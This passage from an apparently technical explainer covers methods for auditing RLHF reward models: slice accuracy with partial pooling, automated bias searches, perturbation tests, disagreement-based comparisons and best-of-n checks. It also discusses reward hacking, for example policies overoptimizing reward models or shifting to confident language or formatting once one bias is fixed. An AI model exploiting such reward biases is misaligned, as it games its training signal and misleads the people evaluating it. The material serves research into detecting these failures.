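Collecting new pairs for every small slice may cost too much. Partial pooling instead combines each slice's own result with the average over slices, giving more weight to the slice's result when it has more pairs:

$$\hat a_k = w_k\, a_k + (1 - w_k)\,\bar a, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \bar a(1-\bar a)/n_k}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average accuracy, and $\tau$ is how much the slices' true accuracies vary. A developer can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance that sampling noise would produce from the variance of the measured accuracies. These four invented slices come from a larger test with an average accuracy of 70% and a $\tau$ of 5 points:

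| Slice | Pairs | Measured accuracy | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 25 | 52% | 23% | 65.9% |
| Math | 400 | 60% | 83% | 61.7% |
| Poetry | 50 | 82% | 37% | 74.5% |
| General chat | 2,000 | 73% | 96% | 72.9% |

Legal questions have the lowest measured accuracy, but the reward model is probably weaker on math. The legal estimate still has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it makes sense to collect more legal pairs before drawing a conclusion.

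Partial pooling assumes that the slices resemble each other, which may be false for the slice that matters most. A reward model trained only for helpfulness can rank most harmlessness pairs backward, and partial pooling would pull that low accuracy toward the average. Developers should therefore also report each slice's measured accuracy and set a separate minimum accuracy for safety.

Each annotator's data is another kind of small slice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each annotator in one dataset preferred various features, using a shared distribution to steady the estimates. Annotators differed most on whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting the shared estimate with up to 16 of an annotator's conversations improved predictions for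 that person's other conversations by only about one point of AUC.

### Finding slices that nobody named

Automated slice discovery looks for groups of similar inputs on which a model fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this for images and medical recordings. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then groups inputs that are similar both in content and in the model's errors, and picks a phrase to describe each group.

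Domino, a tool for finding weak slices (subsets of the data where a model does poorly), was tested on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice. Some of these slices were rare, some had unreliable labels, and in others a misleading feature stopped predicting the answer. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Weak slices may well still exist when such a tool finds none.

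A group that the tool does find may also be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), study participants formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description matched most of a group's images, the model didn't necessarily do badly on images of that kind overall. Ten misranked poems can look like a weakness in poetry even if the reward model ranked 200 other poems correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovery as a way to generate hypotheses. To test one, a developer gathers all the examples that fit the description and measures accuracy on them.

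Deciding which examples belong to a slice can take a lot of labeling. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by asking an annotator to label only the most informative examples. On several slices of a test for toxic comments, they reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice labels.

Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find how the two responses in a preference pair differ. This network describes each pair with about four active features out of 32, and a language model names the features. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, more than any other feature. Many of these refusals were correct, and the winning response was often unsafe. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy on these votes by favoring unsafe answers.

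*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to search a reward model directly for biases. A language model reads responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other language models write counterfactual pairs to test each feature. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores the versions with it higher on average while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the versions without it. The search keeps the most promising features, proposes variations of them and repeats.

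In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, the leader on RewardBench 2, the search found 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics. Ten of them held up on unseen prompts under a stricter test. On questions about political opinions, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. On questions about invented events, it favored responses with made-up details, but the judge preferred those responses only 16% of the time.

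The search found the spacing bias partly by luck, because one of the sampled responses contained a typo and the search tried variations on it. In a test with planted biases, the method did best when a feature appeared in a good share of the responses and was absent from the rest, so it is more likely to miss rare features that optimization could make common. Wang and colleagues also caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because it would hardly ever write text with those features.

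### Testing whether small changes matter

*reWordBench* showed that accuracy can fall when irrelevant details change. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a statistical test for such effects. They measure the reward model's confidence in the chosen response, which is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, before and after a change to the pair. If the change has no systematic effect, a rise in confidence is as likely as a fall of the same size. The test flips the signs of the differences at random $B$ times and counts the $c$ times when the result looks at least as bad as the real one:

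$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

Nine such cases in 999 repetitions give a p-value of 0.01. In a large test set, even a trivial loss of confidence can be statistically significant, so Zang and colleagues also report the effect size, which is the average loss divided by its standard deviation. A loss that averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 10 has an effect size of 0.2. They control for multiple tests with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

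One study tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten changes. Five were to the prompt (such as typing errors or a random web link) and five were to the responses (such as synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation). On chat pairs, 22 models lost significant confidence under at least one change. Fifteen did so under changes of both kinds, although the paper's summary gives 21. Translation affected 22 models and synonyms 20. Results were much more stable on math and code than on chat and safety.

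The audit compares each reward model only with its own results on the original pairs, so a bad model can still pass. Starling 34B passed all ten tests on chat despite its strong bias toward longer responses. A failure doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model, because replacing words with synonyms or translating a response can change its quality.

Zang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using five reward models that did well in the audit and five that did badly. They trained two policies with each reward model, one under ordinary conditions and one with the audit's changes added to the prompts and responses, and GPT-5 compared the two. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often the policy trained with the changes won (Spearman correlation −0.88). This is evidence that the reward models' weaknesses affect the policy, but the training used the same kinds of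 changes as the audit, and picking reward models from the extremes probably strengthened the correlation. GPT-5 also compared only policies trained with the same reward model, so the results don't show which reward model gives the best policy overall.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Most random pairs reveal little about which of two good reward models is better, because both rank them correctly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead select the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then choose the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ that maximize

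$$\Big|\big[r_A(x,y_1) - r_A(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r_B(x,y_1) - r_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

Ten reward models make 45 possible match-ups. Luo and colleagues took the top ten pairs for each match-up, so they needed only 450 judgments to compare all ten models on 1,000 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the pairs. On a sample of 200, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

The ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its contested pairs. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, which leads RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. The same model had strange preferences in Wang and colleagues' search and failed six of the ten tests on chat in Zang and colleagues' audit.

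An agreement of 24.9% means that the model lost about three-quarters of its disagreements with the other nine, not that it is usually wrong. These were extreme cases, and it may still do well on ordinary responses. The ten agreement rates average 50% because the two reward models disagree on nearly every selected pair and only one can be right. The rescaling can also affect which pairs are selected, since a single extreme score squeezes a model's other scores closer together.

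Like an ensemble, this method does not protect against mistakes that all the reward models share, because it selects only pairs on which they disagree.

### A small best-of-n test

The last step is to test what happens when the reward model selects responses. Where a program can check the answers, this test needs no human judgment. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model and checked each one. They removed prompts that the language model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, because the choice of response hardly matters for those prompts.

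One set of 32 responses is enough to estimate the result for any smaller n. Sort the responses by the reward model's score, and let $g_i$ be the true quality of the one ranked $i$-th from the top. If $k$ of the $N$ responses are drawn at random, the expected quality of the one with the highest score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\; g_i$$

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt and, from the highest score to the lowest, they are wrong, right, right and wrong. If we draw one or two of these responses at random and keep the one with the highest score, it is correct 50% of the time. Drawing three lowers this to 25%, and drawing all four lowers it to zero. When average accuracy over many prompts falls like this as more responses are drawn, the selection is overoptimizing the reward model.

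Open-ended prompts need a judge, which can compare the response the reward model selects from 32 with one selected at random, without being told which is which and with the order varied. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The judge should not be the reward model or another model trained on the same preference data, since it could share the same errors. General language models aren't neutral judges either, and *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for their unknown biases because earlier work mostly examined known ones. Having people judge some of the comparisons is a useful check.

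Someone should also read the selected responses. If a flaw appears in one of every 1,000 responses, and the reward model overrates it enough that a response with the flaw always wins, about 3% of the winners from 32 samples will have it, or roughly six in 200. A reader may notice six strange answers, although a flaw this rare hardly affects accuracy. But selecting from 32 responses moves the output only about 2.5 nats from the starting policy, so this test can't rule out failures that appear later in a long PPO run.

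### Does fixing a weak slice improve the policy?

Several experiments show that developers can repair a reward model where it is weak. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, and its accuracy on the safety domain of RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, far below chance. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 training pairs that showed the strongest signs of favoring unsafe answers raised that accuracy to 46.2%, without a significant loss elsewhere. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspected shortcuts from just 50 pairs, and fine-tuning against these shortcuts improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to search for its failures, and reports that fine-tuning on those failures made reward models more robust on average.

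Fixing a reward model's errors in one area can also make it worse in others. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 contested pairs. Its RewardBench 2 scores rose by 7.1 points on ties and 4.5 on math, but fell by 5.4 on focus and 1.6 on safety. They report an overall gain of 3.1 points, but the unweighted mean of the six published scores rises by only 1.2, from 56.8 to 58.0. When each domain is weighted by its number of prompts, the mean falls slightly, from 60.8 to 60.2.

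When annotator groups want different things, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The test set had only about 240 comparisons, roughly 80 per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. The overall gain is too large to be noise, but the smaller gap could easily be noise. The researchers did not train a policy.

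Separate reward models work poorly for small groups, which have little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied this with MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains one reward model per group and then optimizes the policy for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

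where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. On movie reviews, where a simulated majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the policy served it nearly as well as the majority. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of features from everyone's comparisons and only a few weights for each group, much as partial pooling combines the results of small slices. Across tasks in sentiment, math and dialogue, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

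Other methods change the training objective for a single model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO to minimize the loss on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) doesn't need groups. It trains the reward model for the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) compared policies directly. Methods that gave extra weight to the worst group or to high-loss examples beat ordinary PPO, and a method that inferred the groups during training did even better.

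These results suggest that focusing on weak groups can improve a policy, but they don't show that breaking down accuracy identifies the right groups. The most useful experiment would audit an ordinary reward model, repair its weakest slice, and train one policy with the original model and another with the repaired one. People would then compare the two policies on that slice and on everything else. Using PPO would matter because the repair could then affect unrelated prompts too.

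### What a breakdown can't show

A breakdown can only reveal failures that occur in the test pairs. Movva and colleagues point out that if both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the labels can't show which values people prefer. They compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. In one, the responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model wrote sets of four deliberately diverse responses, which differed more in content and values. More annotators would not have supplied the variety missing from either dataset.

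Developers often test robot reward models by checking that the reward rises over time in videos of successful attempts. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, instead tested three such models on real attempts of varying quality that people had ranked. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models' rewards kept rising. Breaking down the results on successful attempts could not have revealed this error. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, which are costly to collect and often left out of datasets, so the models can't learn from them either.

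Slices also become less informative once developers optimize for them. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a reward model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and keeps the one that does best on a slice of 100 pairs. The winner will score about 79% on average, even though its true accuracy is still 70%. A developer can guard against this by holding back some pairs until the final choice and replacing them after use.

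Fresh pairs correct the accuracy figure, but they don't fix a repair that is too narrow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that mitigating a single bias redirects optimization pressure. A policy that can no longer raise its reward with longer answers may turn to confident language or formatting instead, and new pairs that test only for length would still make the repair look successful.
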